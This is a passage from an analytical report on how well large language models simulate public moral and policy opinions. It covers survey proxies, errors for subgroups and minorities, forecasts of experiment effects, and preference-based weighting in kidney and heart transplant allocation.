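The second half of the 2026 paper uses questions closer to those that governments ask. They come from the International Social Survey Programme's module on family and gender roles, which surveys a representative sample of at least 1,000 adults in each participating country. Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) to estimate the average answer in each of 32 countries to 36 questions about moral values with fixed answer options. The survey organisers published the data in August 2025, after both models' training had ended.

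GPT-4.1's estimates correlated with the real national averages at 0.60 and Llama's at 0.50, or 0.68 and 0.52 when the researchers pooled all the countries. These correlations are much lower than 0.97, but GPT-4.1's typical error was only about two-thirds of a point, smaller than GPT-5's error on the moral scenarios. The error was smaller partly because the family questions had shorter scales (five options in the example the paper prints). Much of the fall in correlation is probably due to the effect in the second row of the table above, since average answers to mainstream survey questions tend to be closer together than ratings of kindness and cruelty.

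Which model is better depends on the measure, since GPT-4.1 had the higher correlation and Llama had the smaller error. A department that wanted to know which of several views was most popular might prefer GPT-4.1, while one that needed the level of support might prefer Llama. Accuracy also varied by country, with GPT-4.1's typical error ranging from 0.5 points for the United States to 0.9 for Japan.

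Predicting individuals was much harder. For 500 real respondents in each country, the researchers gave Llama the person's sex, age, country, education, work history and religion, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Llama then answered all the questions as that person. Across 547,419 answers, the correlation with the same people's real answers was 0.28, so the personas accounted for about 8% of the variation. No model could predict perfectly from these seven facts, because people who share all seven still disagree. But because a persona reads like a particular person, users can easily forget how little information about the real person it contains.

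### Changing one word

Schröder and colleagues published their average ratings to make a different argument. They reason that an LLM learns from text, so it should do well on wording that resembles its training data, but it isn't guaranteed to respond like a person when similar words mean something different. They rewrote the 30 scenarios to change the meaning while keeping almost all the words. In one original scenario, a man cut off a village elder's beard to "shame" him, and in the rewritten version he did it to "shave" him.

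Researchers randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the old or the new versions of a set of moral scenarios. They also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The models' correlations with human ratings fell from 0.97–0.99 on the old versions to 0.46–0.64 on the new ones. Average human ratings changed by 2.2 points per scenario between versions, while GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42.

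| Original → new version | Human average | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Closing the elevator before an elderly neighbour → mosquito gets in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

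Some of the fall in correlation was inevitable because the human averages for the new versions are closer together, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, compared with 2.9 for the originals. But prediction errors of the size that gives a correlation of 0.97 on the originals would still give about 0.87 on the new versions, so most of the fall comes from the models making larger errors on the new scenarios.

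In their reply, Dillion and colleagues object that many of the new scenarios, such as the one with the elderly mosquito, barely make sense. If a scenario confuses people, their average rating is a poor target for any model. When Dillion and colleagues asked participants to rate how confusing each scenario was, Schröder and colleagues' rewrites averaged 2.70, compared with 1.58 for Dillion and colleagues' own. People also disagreed more about how to judge Schröder and colleagues' rewrites.

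Their four models did 1.08 points worse on Schröder and colleagues' new versions than on the old ones. Adjusting for confusion reduced the gap to 0.63 points, which was still statistically significant. Adjusting for human disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

This reply is about half right. The elderly mosquito is a bad test item, and the 72 clearer rewrites show that LLMs can follow a change in meaning when people understand the new scenario. However, the 95% confidence interval around the final estimate of 0.44 runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no gap or with one as large as the researchers started with. Adjusting for disagreement is also questionable because, as Dillion and colleagues acknowledge, the scenarios that divide people may be the same ones that models predict poorly. Schröder and colleagues had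 also told both the people and the models that strange wording was not a mistake. The prisoner scenario was not confusing, yet GPT-4o-mini's answer was off by more than five points.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current one may well respond to the word "rightfully". But policy drafts often differ by a single word that changes the meaning, as with "doctors may consider age" and "doctors must consider age". A model that rates these two drafts alike is no use for choosing between them.

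### Two publics with the same average

An average, however accurate, leaves out how far people disagree. Suppose two towns rate a triage policy from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (fully acceptable):

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| Town B | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 3 |

Suppose everyone in Town A is indifferent about an issue and Town B is sharply divided, but both towns have the same average judgment. A model that predicted Town A's answers for Town B would match the average exactly but get every resident's answer wrong.

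Total variation distance captures the difference. To calculate it, take the gap between the two percentages for each possible answer, add up the gaps, and halve the total:

TVD = ½ × (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + …)

For the two towns, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1, the largest possible value. A value of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 0.27 means 27% of one group would have to change their answers to match the other. If there are only two possible answers, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the distance is the difference between the two groups' percentages for either answer.

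Dillion and colleagues compared four ways to get a distribution of answers from an LLM. In repeated sampling, researchers ask the same question hundreds of times at a high randomness setting and treat the answers as a population. With personas, they ask the model to answer as different described people. They can also ask the model to estimate the average and standard deviation of human answers, then use those estimates to define a bell-shaped curve cut off at the ends of the scale. Or they can ask the model what share of people would choose each answer.

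| Method | GPT-5, moral scenarios | GPT-4.1, family values | Llama 3.3, family values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling (500 times) | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Personas | not tested | not tested | 0.37 |
| Average and standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Share choosing each answer | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The figures are total variation distances from the human answers, so lower is better, and those for family values pool all 32 countries. Repeated sampling did worst in every column. An LLM's randomness setting controls how often it picks a less likely word, and there is no reason for it to match how much people disagree. In practice, the model gives nearly the same answer each time. Personas reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. As Recht puts it, LLMs treat all computer science professors in their forties who write a blog as if they would respond alike.

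Asking the models directly for the share of people who would choose each answer worked much better, and GPT-4.1's 0.13 on family values is impressive. GPT-5's 0.27 on the moral scenarios is harder to interpret. Some of it is noise in the human data, because a limited number of raters spread over nine possible answers won't exactly match the population's percentages. The measure also counts a shift from 3 to 4 as heavily as one from −4 to 4. Even so, a department could not substitute such an estimate for the survey's own results.

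The best method depends on the model. Qwen came closest to the human averages on the moral scenarios, but when asked for shares, it gave usable answers for only 81 of the 144 scenarios and scored 0.55 on those. It did better when asked for an average and a standard deviation.

Nicole Meister, an engineering graduate student quoted in Stanford's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects*, has tried two other approaches. The first uses the probabilities that the model internally assigns to each answer option, but these did not closely resemble the distribution of human answers. The second adds real data on a related question to the prompt. For example, an LLM better predicts Democrats' and Republicans' views on the morality of drinking alcohol when the prompt includes how each party's supporters answered a question about drunk driving. This works less well for tastes than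 for opinions, because liking war books is weak evidence of whether someone likes mysteries.

These comparisons also change how to interpret the earlier finding in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that LLMs match human moral judgments well only where people largely agree. That study used repeated sampling, putting each dilemma to the model as many times as there were human answers. A method that produces near-unanimous answers will fit people only when they are also near-unanimous, so part of the gap may come from the method. The method probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the models in the 2026 study also made larger errors about the average on scenarios that divided people.

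### Predicting disagreement, and predicting error

A proxy would be much safer if it came with a reliable warning. Dillion and colleagues looked for two kinds, one for questions on which people are likely to disagree and one for questions the model is likely to get wrong.

The LLMs were moderately accurate at predicting how much people disagreed, enough to sort questions roughly into settled and contested ones. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation of human ratings correlated with the true values at 0.53, and the estimates from the two older GPT models correlated at 0.32 and 0.35.

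The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The researchers had each GPT model state its confidence in its rating from 1 to 7. GPT-5's confidence had essentially no relationship with the size of its error (a correlation of −0.02), and GPT-4o-mini tended to be further off when it was more confident. GPT-5 did report more confidence on scenarios where its predicted shares were closer to the human ones, and Llama's confidence was slightly informative on the family questions. But no pattern held across the models, so a user can't tell in advance whether high confidence from a particular model indicates an accurate prediction.

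The models tended to make larger errors on scenarios where people disagreed more. When the standard deviation of human ratings was one point higher, the models' errors were also about one point larger. A department could therefore ask the LLM to predict how much people would disagree about each question in its draft survey, and send the questions it expects to be contested to real respondents first. This would miss some, given a correlation of 0.53.

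### Predicting the effect of a change

Policymakers often care less about the level of support for a policy than about what would change it. For example, they may want to know whether more people would accept the triage policy if the leaflet explained why age is used to break ties. Researchers answer such questions with experiments that randomly assign people to see different versions. The effect is the difference between the groups' answers.

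The largest test of LLMs on this task is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* study that Bickley discusses. It covers 70 preregistered survey experiments, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting data. The experiments measured 469 effects in representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in total. The team had GPT-4 answer as a range of simulated Americans who had each seen one version of an experiment, and calculated each predicted effect by comparing the simulated groups.

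The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants, and it did about as well on experiments whose results came out after its training data ended. In a second set, made up of 15 megastudies (very large experiments that test many treatments at once), the correlations were lower, but so were those of pooled expert forecasts.

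As with the moral ratings, the correlation was high but the scale was wrong. GPT-4 overestimated the effects by a factor of about two. This error would matter even in a pilot study, which many researchers consider a safe use. The number of respondents an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a department that plans its survey around an effect twice as large as the real one will recruit only a quarter of the people it needs. It may then conclude that the better leaflet made no difference.

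Luke Hewitt, one of the researchers, told Stanford that newer models are harder to test because their training data include more of the published studies and some models can search the web. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, avoids this problem by using only results that became public after each model's training data ended. The sample has 1,459 questions about 36 studies, nearly all randomized trials. Two exceptions evaluated real policies, a ban on phones in schools and a restriction on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Without web access, the LLMs read the researchers' plan for each study and forecast the effects directly, without simulating respondents.

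The newest model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome that half of people choose, this is under three percentage points. Most of the effects were small, so simple rules also had small errors. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers gives a median error of 0.082. On mean squared error, which penalizes large misses more heavily, Astra did about 39% better than that rule and 47% better than always predicting zero. Vivalt compares the LLMs with simple rules like these, not with experts forecasting the same trials.

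Two findings are more encouraging than those from the older models. In the most recent set of papers, the real effect was larger by 0.86 units for each extra unit that Astra forecast, a mild exaggeration compared with GPT-4's doubling. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models they did so in 75% to 83% of cases. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so the models' stated uncertainty was a useful warning, unlike GPT-5's confidence scores on moral questions. Better models may explain part of both differences. The form of the question probably matters too, since Vivalt asked for the range in which a measurable result would fall, while Dillion and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 7.

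Vivalt cautions that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast, and forecasts did tend to be better when the plan was longer, so a department would have to describe its proposal just as fully. The trials also measured economic outcomes, such as whether a visitor to an online shop bought something. Astra's accuracy in forecasting purchases gives a department some reason to try it on the leaflet about age and ventilators, but the department would still need to test the leaflet on real readers to measure the forecast's error.

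## Whose views do simulated respondents misrepresent?

Simulated respondents can be close to the public on average but badly wrong about some groups within it. Several research teams have compared simulated and real answers group by group. Most used opinion polls on politics and everyday life, which come with good human data, and few used moral dilemmas. The errors won't be exactly the same size for a question about ventilators, but they are likely to be of the same kinds because the same methods produce the answers.

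### Pew's digital twins

In a study published by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in September 2026, Smith and five colleagues built AI digital twins from people's profile information and compared the twins' answers with the results of high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly overall, and their errors were larger for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

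*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Such overstated agreement could easily mislead a health department. Suppose 80% of adults accept its triage policy and 20% object. A simulated survey that puts acceptance at 97% would get the majority view right but suggest that there are hardly any objectors to consult.

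Republicans make up nearly half of American voters, so small numbers alone can't explain the errors in simulating their views.

Pew has a stake in the result because its work depends on surveying people. *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) sets out its policy of not using AI to create or model public opinion. Verasight, which has published the longest series of tests, has a similar interest because it sells surveys. These interests are less worrying because independent academics have, on the whole, found similar results.

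### Good on familiar questions, worse on new ones

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, August 2025), the first report in Verasight's series, compared LLM answers with a survey of 1,500 US adults. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the main figures. On approval of President Trump and on which party people would back for Congress, the models missed the survey percentages by 4 to 23 points. The average error for core demographic groups was about 8 points. For Black respondents, the error reached 15 points on disapproval of Trump, and for one smaller group it was 30.

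Some of that error is noise in the human data. A survey of 1,500 American adults will include roughly 180 Black respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so a 15-point error is too large for sampling alone to explain. But a group that makes up 1% of the population would have only 15 respondents and a margin of about 25 points. A 30-point error for a group that small would be weak evidence of a flaw in the model.

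Verasight then tried to fix the problem by switching to GPT-5 and adding data on voter turnout and a marker of each person's attitudes. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that neither change reliably improved accuracy. The LLM could approximate answers to the most common poll questions but failed on most of the novel ones.

A later Verasight test used a system of digital twins called THESEUS. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* gives these errors:

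| What the twins estimated | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Which party people would back for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Newer or lower-profile questions | up to 12.8 |
| All adults | 6.6 |
| Independents | 10.4 |
| Republicans | 11.7 |
| Democrats | 13.8 |

The first two results are as accurate as many real polls. But pollsters ask those questions every week and newspapers report the answers, so a model could do well by knowing the published figures. A draft triage policy would raise a new question, and on new questions the twins were up to seven times worse. Raising the number of twins from 500 to 5,000 cut the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as one would expect when most of the error is bias.

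The error for every party is larger than the error for all adults because errors in opposite directions cancel when the parties are combined. For example, if two parties are the same size, and 90% of one and 10% of the other favour a policy, overall support is 50%. A model that estimates 76% and 22% is wrong by 14 points about the first party and 12 points about the second, but its overall estimate of 49% is wrong by only one point. Verasight found that THESEUS made this kind of mistake, estimating every group's views as closer to an even split than they were.

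Pew's twins made groups look more different than they are, while Verasight's made them look more alike. Both results can be right, because the two organisations used different systems and questions. A department therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as shrinking all simulated gaps by half, without knowing how its own system behaves on its own topic.

### Worse than ignoring the group

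*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), which comes from outside the polling industry, provides the most damaging comparison. It compares persona-prompted responses from three leading LLMs with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The groups differed by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

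Ratto compared the models with a simple rule that predicts the whole survey's average answer for every group. Across the surveys, models that were told which group was answering were less accurate than this rule. For example, if 55% of the public and 60% of unemployed people support a measure, the rule is off by 5 points for unemployed people. A model that predicts 70% correctly predicts that they are more supportive, but it is off by 10 points.

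The rule needs a real survey to supply the average, so a department without one can't use it. But on this evidence, a department that has surveyed the general public would do better to use the rule than an LLM to estimate what each group thinks.

Ratto also found the models less accurate for disadvantaged groups, meaning people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and racial and ethnic minorities. Whether the models compressed or exaggerated group differences depended on the topic, which fits the conflicting results from Pew and Verasight. The models rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions they erased real differences in access to services and other lived experience, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race.

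That last pattern is a particular problem for ethics. Suppose a triage policy estimates a patient's chance of survival partly from past hospital records. People who have had trouble getting appointments will have fewer records and might object to the policy for that reason. A model that doesn't account for the difference in access has no basis for predicting this objection, even if it accurately predicts the group's political views.

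### Black Republicans and the order of the facts

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) examines how LLMs arrive at their answers. The researchers gave 18 models descriptions of real people from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey, and compared the models' predictions with those people's stated views on a wide range of policies. They could therefore check the predictions both for individuals and for the public as a whole. The models beat random guessing, and larger ones generally did better, but the researchers judged the predictions too inaccurate for marketers or public officials to rely on.

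On every issue in the study, the models relied heavily on a person's party and much less on their other characteristics. Party is a good guide to the views of a typical Republican or Democrat, but a poor one for people whose party is unusual among people like them. Accuracy fell substantially for less common combinations, such as Black Republicans. Shor and colleagues point out that this contradicts the hope of using simulated respondents for groups that surveys seldom reach.

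The researchers also changed the order of the facts in each description while keeping the wording the same. For example, "Republican, aged 52, Black, living in Ohio" and "Black, living in Ohio, aged 52, Republican" describe the same man. Reordering the facts could shift estimates of overall public opinion by ten percentage points or more.

A shift of that size is enough to reverse most comparisons between two drafts of a policy. It also gives whoever runs the simulation an unwelcome freedom, since an official who wanted a particular result could reorder the facts until it appeared and truthfully report that every description was accurate. (The same trick gives the department a cheap check. If shuffling the facts changes the answer, the answer isn't worth much.)

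The draft dates from January 2026, so its models are older than today's. Shor and colleagues saw too little improvement between model generations to expect the problems to go away. Ratto's results from December 2026 suggest that the problems persist, at least for group differences.

### Where the errors come from

At least four mechanisms could produce these errors, and they call for different remedies.

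Simulated respondents can misrepresent a group because LLMs learn about it from what people write, and some groups write far less than others. Text about a group may also come from outsiders. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that writers seldom state their own identity, so the words "blind woman" often come from a sighted person describing blind women. An LLM that answers "as a blind woman" will then draw on outsiders' descriptions. In a study of four LLMs, 16 identities and 3,200 human participants, they compared the models' answers with those of group members and with outsiders' attempts to imitate the group. The models' answers were often closer to the imitations.

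Sparse or second-hand text would explain why models do worse for people with little education or income. It doesn't explain the errors about Republicans, who have written a great deal. Those errors may come more from personas reducing a group to its stereotype. Each label in a persona strongly affects what an LLM writes next. If the persona includes "Catholic", the model may answer a question about withdrawing life support with Church teaching, though many Catholics would decide on other grounds. Shor and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLMs exaggerated the difference between men's and women's views on the harms of misinformation. Wang and colleagues raise the related objection that prompting by identity treats the identity as the cause of a person's opinions.

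Too little variation within groups is a separate problem, and it would remain even if the model's picture of the typical member were perfect. LLM training rewards the prediction of likely text, which pushes personas towards the likeliest answer. In the extreme case, where every persona gives its group's most common answer, the results look like this:

| Real support in groups A and B | Real gap | Simulated support | Simulated gap |
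|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 100% and 0% | 100 points |
| 90% and 60% | 30 points | 100% and 100% | 0 points |

A modest difference between groups becomes total opposition if they fall on opposite sides of 50%, and a larger difference disappears if they fall on the same side. Real models are less extreme, but this arithmetic may explain how one method can exaggerate gaps on some topics and erase them on others, and why Pew's twins made some answers look nearly universal. It can't explain why THESEUS pulled groups towards the middle.

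There is also direct evidence of low variation. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 the characteristics of real respondents to the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, and had it answer as each of them how warmly they felt towards social and political groups. The average answers were close to the real ones, but they varied less than people's do, and the statistical relationships between people's characteristics and their feelings were often wrong. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 LLMs with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. They studied how opinions relate to each other, for instance how well a person's view on one issue predicts their view on another, and concluded that the personas distort this structure.

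The remaining mechanism is training to avoid some answers. After an LLM has learned from text, its developer usually trains it further to be helpful and inoffensive. That suits an assistant, but a survey has to include people who are prejudiced, badly informed or uninterested. In Verasight's first test, about 3% of people said "don't know", and even the best model almost never did. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff later asked 2,000 US adults and a matching simulated sample questions submitted by outside researchers. When respondents could tick several options, the LLM practically never ticked some of them. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* flags options that more than 5% of people chose but fewer than 1% of simulated respondents did.

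In a sample of 2,000, 5% is 100 people, and the department would want to know if they had chosen "I would not trust the doctors to apply this rule fairly". Verasight's data don't show that safety training makes rare answers disappear, because low variation would have the same effect. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after safety training.

Asking an LLM directly for the share of people who would choose each answer avoids the lack of variation among simulated respondents, and it worked better than personas in tests by Dillion and colleagues. But it does not correct a misrepresentation of the group's views, because the estimated shares come from the same training text.

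### The best evidence on the other side

The idea of silicon samples comes from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023). Critics had complained that GPT-3, an early LLM, was biased. Argyle and colleagues replied that it had many biases, which matched those of different groups, so a suitable description could bring out the right one. They called this property algorithmic fidelity. To test it, they wrote thousands of short first-person backstories from real respondents' answers to the American National Election Study, and had GPT-3 complete each with a vote for president. Its predictions correlated with the real votes at 0.90 or higher in 2012, 2016 and 2020. The 2020 result is the most impressive because GPT-3's training text ended before that election.

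But the backstories included party and ideology, and anyone who knows an American's party can usually guess the vote. Few moral questions have such a convenient predictor. Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT did worse when they left party and ideology out. (Shor and colleagues note with some irritation that later papers tend to cite the Bisbee study as a success for simulation, because of its accurate averages.)

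The case is stronger when the model has much more information about each person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. An LLM then read each transcript and answered the General Social Survey as that person. The agents matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

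The 85% is the agents' accuracy, about 69%, divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own earlier answers, about 81%. This adjustment is reasonable because a model should not have to be more consistent than the person it imitates. Agents that had only demographic facts scored about 71% rather than 85%, so the interviews clearly helped. They also reduced the differences in accuracy between racial groups and between ideological groups, which makes long interviews the most promising remedy for the errors in this section.

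Later tests of detailed twins have had less favorable results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Toubia and colleagues built twins from people's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, using *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset on over 2,000 Americans assembled for this purpose. They ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was about 0.2. The detailed twins were only modestly more accurate than the same LLM without personal information.

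A correlation of 0.2 and a score of 85% are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose 80% of people say yes to a yes-or-no question, and people repeat their own answers 90% of the time. A model that always says yes is right 80% of the time and scores 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, on the measure that Park and colleagues used. But its answers have no correlation with individuals' answers, because it gives the same answer for everyone. The studies' methods also differ. Park and colleagues used interviews and a well-known survey, while Toubia and colleagues used questionnaires and new experiments, which are probably closer to what a department would ask.

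Toubia and colleagues name five distortions: stereotyping, too little individuality, lower accuracy for some groups, ideological bias, and hyper-rationality. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. This familiar pattern appeared even though each person had given 500 answers, so there was presumably no shortage of data about the less educated participants. Hyper-rationality means that the twins' answers show better reasoning and more knowledge than those of the people they represent. An ethics committee that used twins to test whether patients would understand a consent form could therefore approve one that confuses real patients.

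Gallup is testing simulated answers that also come from interviews, which about 1,000 members of its panel gave starting in autumn 2025. Its early findings are encouraging, but they concern estimates for the general population, which are easier to get right than individuals' answers. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) found that data beyond demographics made LLMs significantly more accurate at predicting people's incomes and how much money they would want for giving up certain goods. Accuracy still varied between demographic groups.

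Real surveys have problems too, as defenders of simulation can fairly point out. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* describes polls in which some participants don't answer in good faith, and others in which people use AI to fake responses in bulk. A simulated sample might well be better than a cheap online poll full of such answers. But the fake answers would also mislead the department about small groups, which is a reason to pay for a better survey.

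### People who are few, or who leave little text

The people an ethics rule protects often belong to the groups for which simulation works worst. Some of these groups are small, and others are large but write little that an LLM could learn from.

Residents of care homes are an example of the second kind. Britain has hundreds of thousands of them, but most of what appears online about life in a care home comes from relatives, staff, journalists and inspectors. There might be only a few hundred people with a particular rare disease, but some write at length in patient forums, so an LLM could conceivably simulate them quite well. In the survey by Wilkinson and colleagues, most respondents endorsed giving people with profound learning disabilities lower priority for ventilators. People with these disabilities are both few and unable to write about themselves, so everything an LLM has learned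 about them comes from others.

Errors about small groups are also hard to detect. To measure a group's opinion to within ten percentage points, a department needs answers from about 100 of its members. If the group makes up 1% of the population, an ordinary survey would need nearly 10,000 respondents to include that many. The department would have to recruit members directly, through clinics or patient organisations, and would then already be talking to the people whose views it wanted to simulate. Twins built from long interviews have the same problem, because they can represent a group only if researchers have found and interviewed some of its members. The department could still save effort by putting later questions to the twins, but the early results from Toubia and colleagues give little reason to trust the answers.

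Even if ordinary consultation misses these people too, it is doubtful that a simulated care-home resident is better than none for estimating numbers, given that Ratto's models did worse than the public average. It is more plausible that simulated residents help in listing possible objections. If one complains that the policy counts hearing loss as frailty, somebody can check whether it does, even if the complaint isn't typical. The danger comes when the simulated residents raise no complaint, since models that leave out rare answers and differences in lived experience will often produce none.

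Wang and colleagues, who are critical of replacing human participants, accept that simulation may be justified where taking part could harm people. A study of how bereaved parents judge a triage policy might qualify, at least while the researchers are still working out which questions are needlessly painful. (Whether it is wrong to speak for a group in this way, even accurately, is a separate matter.)

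A department that does simulate a small group should at least use more than one model. Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question, so disagreement between them suggests that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because the models learned from much of the same text.

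## Should predicted moral preferences guide triage and organ allocation?

Organ allocation is where researchers have come closest to building the public's moral judgments into a working decision system. Transplant agencies already use algorithms to match donors with patients. In kidney exchanges, a committee usually decides which patients the algorithm should prioritize, often by a process outsiders can't follow. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried estimating these priorities from ordinary people's choices instead.

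A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing but incompatible donor. Two patients can swap donors if each can use the other's, and some exchanges arrange loops of three or four pairs. The standard algorithm searches for the combination of swaps that produces the most transplants, and picks one arbitrarily when several tie.

### From choices to weights

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people, recruited online, which patient features a kidney allocation policy should and should not consider. Age had the most mentions, with 80 in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had used age as an example. Next came health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use (53 in favour and 5 against), and general health (44 and 9).

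The researchers turned these into three contrasts: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That gives eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people decided, for each pair, who should get the only kidney.

To convert the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a choice model that gives each patient profile a score *p*:

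P(people pick *i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ ÷ (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
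| 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

By this formula, about 81% of people would pick the first patient over the second (1 ÷ 1.236 = 0.81), but only 60% would pick a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank.

The scores measure how reliably people pick one patient over another, not the value of saving each patient. The seven lower scores add up to 0.48, which is less than the top score alone, so an algorithm that maximised the total score would save one healthy young light drinker instead of seven other people, one of each remaining type. The survey respondents did not endorse that choice, because they never had to compare one patient with several.

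For this reason, Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then chooses the combination of that size with the highest total score, so it never gives up a transplant to favour a preferred patient.

### Breaking ties is not a small matter

The researchers compared the two algorithms in 20 simulated runs of five years each. Both found matches for about 62% of pairs. The standard algorithm matched all eight profiles at about the same rate, but the tie-breaking version matched the most popular profile nearly twice as often as the least popular.

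Almost all of the difference between the algorithms was in pairs that were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. Other pairs usually found a match under either algorithm. So the weights would make a match much less likely for a 70-year-old who used to drink heavily if her pair was hard to match, but would affect her little otherwise. Using weights only to break ties does limit their effect, but that isn't a good enough reason to approve them without scrutiny.

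When Freedman and colleagues replaced the exact weights with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results barely changed. A tie-breaking model therefore needs to predict how people rank patients, but not how strongly they prefer one to another. This suits proxies, which tend to predict the order of preferences better than their strength, although the margins between ranks in the middle of the table are fairly narrow.

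Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Their online participants may not resemble the general population, and were not told the outlook for a patient whose skin cancer is in remission. The researchers would want patients, donors, surgeons and policymakers to help set any weights used in practice.

### Asking about results instead of patients

A person who picks patient A over patient B is in effect proposing a rule, usually without knowing how it would affect everyone else on the waiting list. Johnston, Blessenohl and Vayanos instead asked about the effects of allocation policies in their 2020 work on COVID-19 triage. According to *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), their approach presents people with pairs of policies that differ in their effects on welfare. A health department with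 two drafts of a ventilator policy could present them to the public in the same way.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) developed the idea furthest in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of the US heart allocation system. In one example, option B meant 692 fewer waiting-list deaths a year than option A, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged areas. Software chose each person's questions based on their earlier answers and needed about 40 questions per person to estimate how much weight they put on each of six goals. On average, life-years gained per heart got 0.37 of the total weight and survival on the waiting list got 0.28. Transplant rates for socially disadvantaged patients and for patients who are biologically hard to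 match got about 0.1 each.

The researchers then trained an allocation policy to meet these goals and simulated it on real patient records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

Most of that improvement didn't depend on anyone's moral preferences, however. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted life-years to gain scored 92%. Using the survey mainly improved fairness. Under the new policy, 66.2% of waiting patients from disadvantaged areas received a heart, compared with 60.8% under the simple one. That gain may well be worth having, but a survey of 26 academics is a poor basis for deciding how much fairness a country wants.

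Survey questions about results still raise hard questions about patients. A policy that gives the most weight to life-years will tend to pass over older people and people whose disabilities shorten their lives, even if the survey didn't mention either group.

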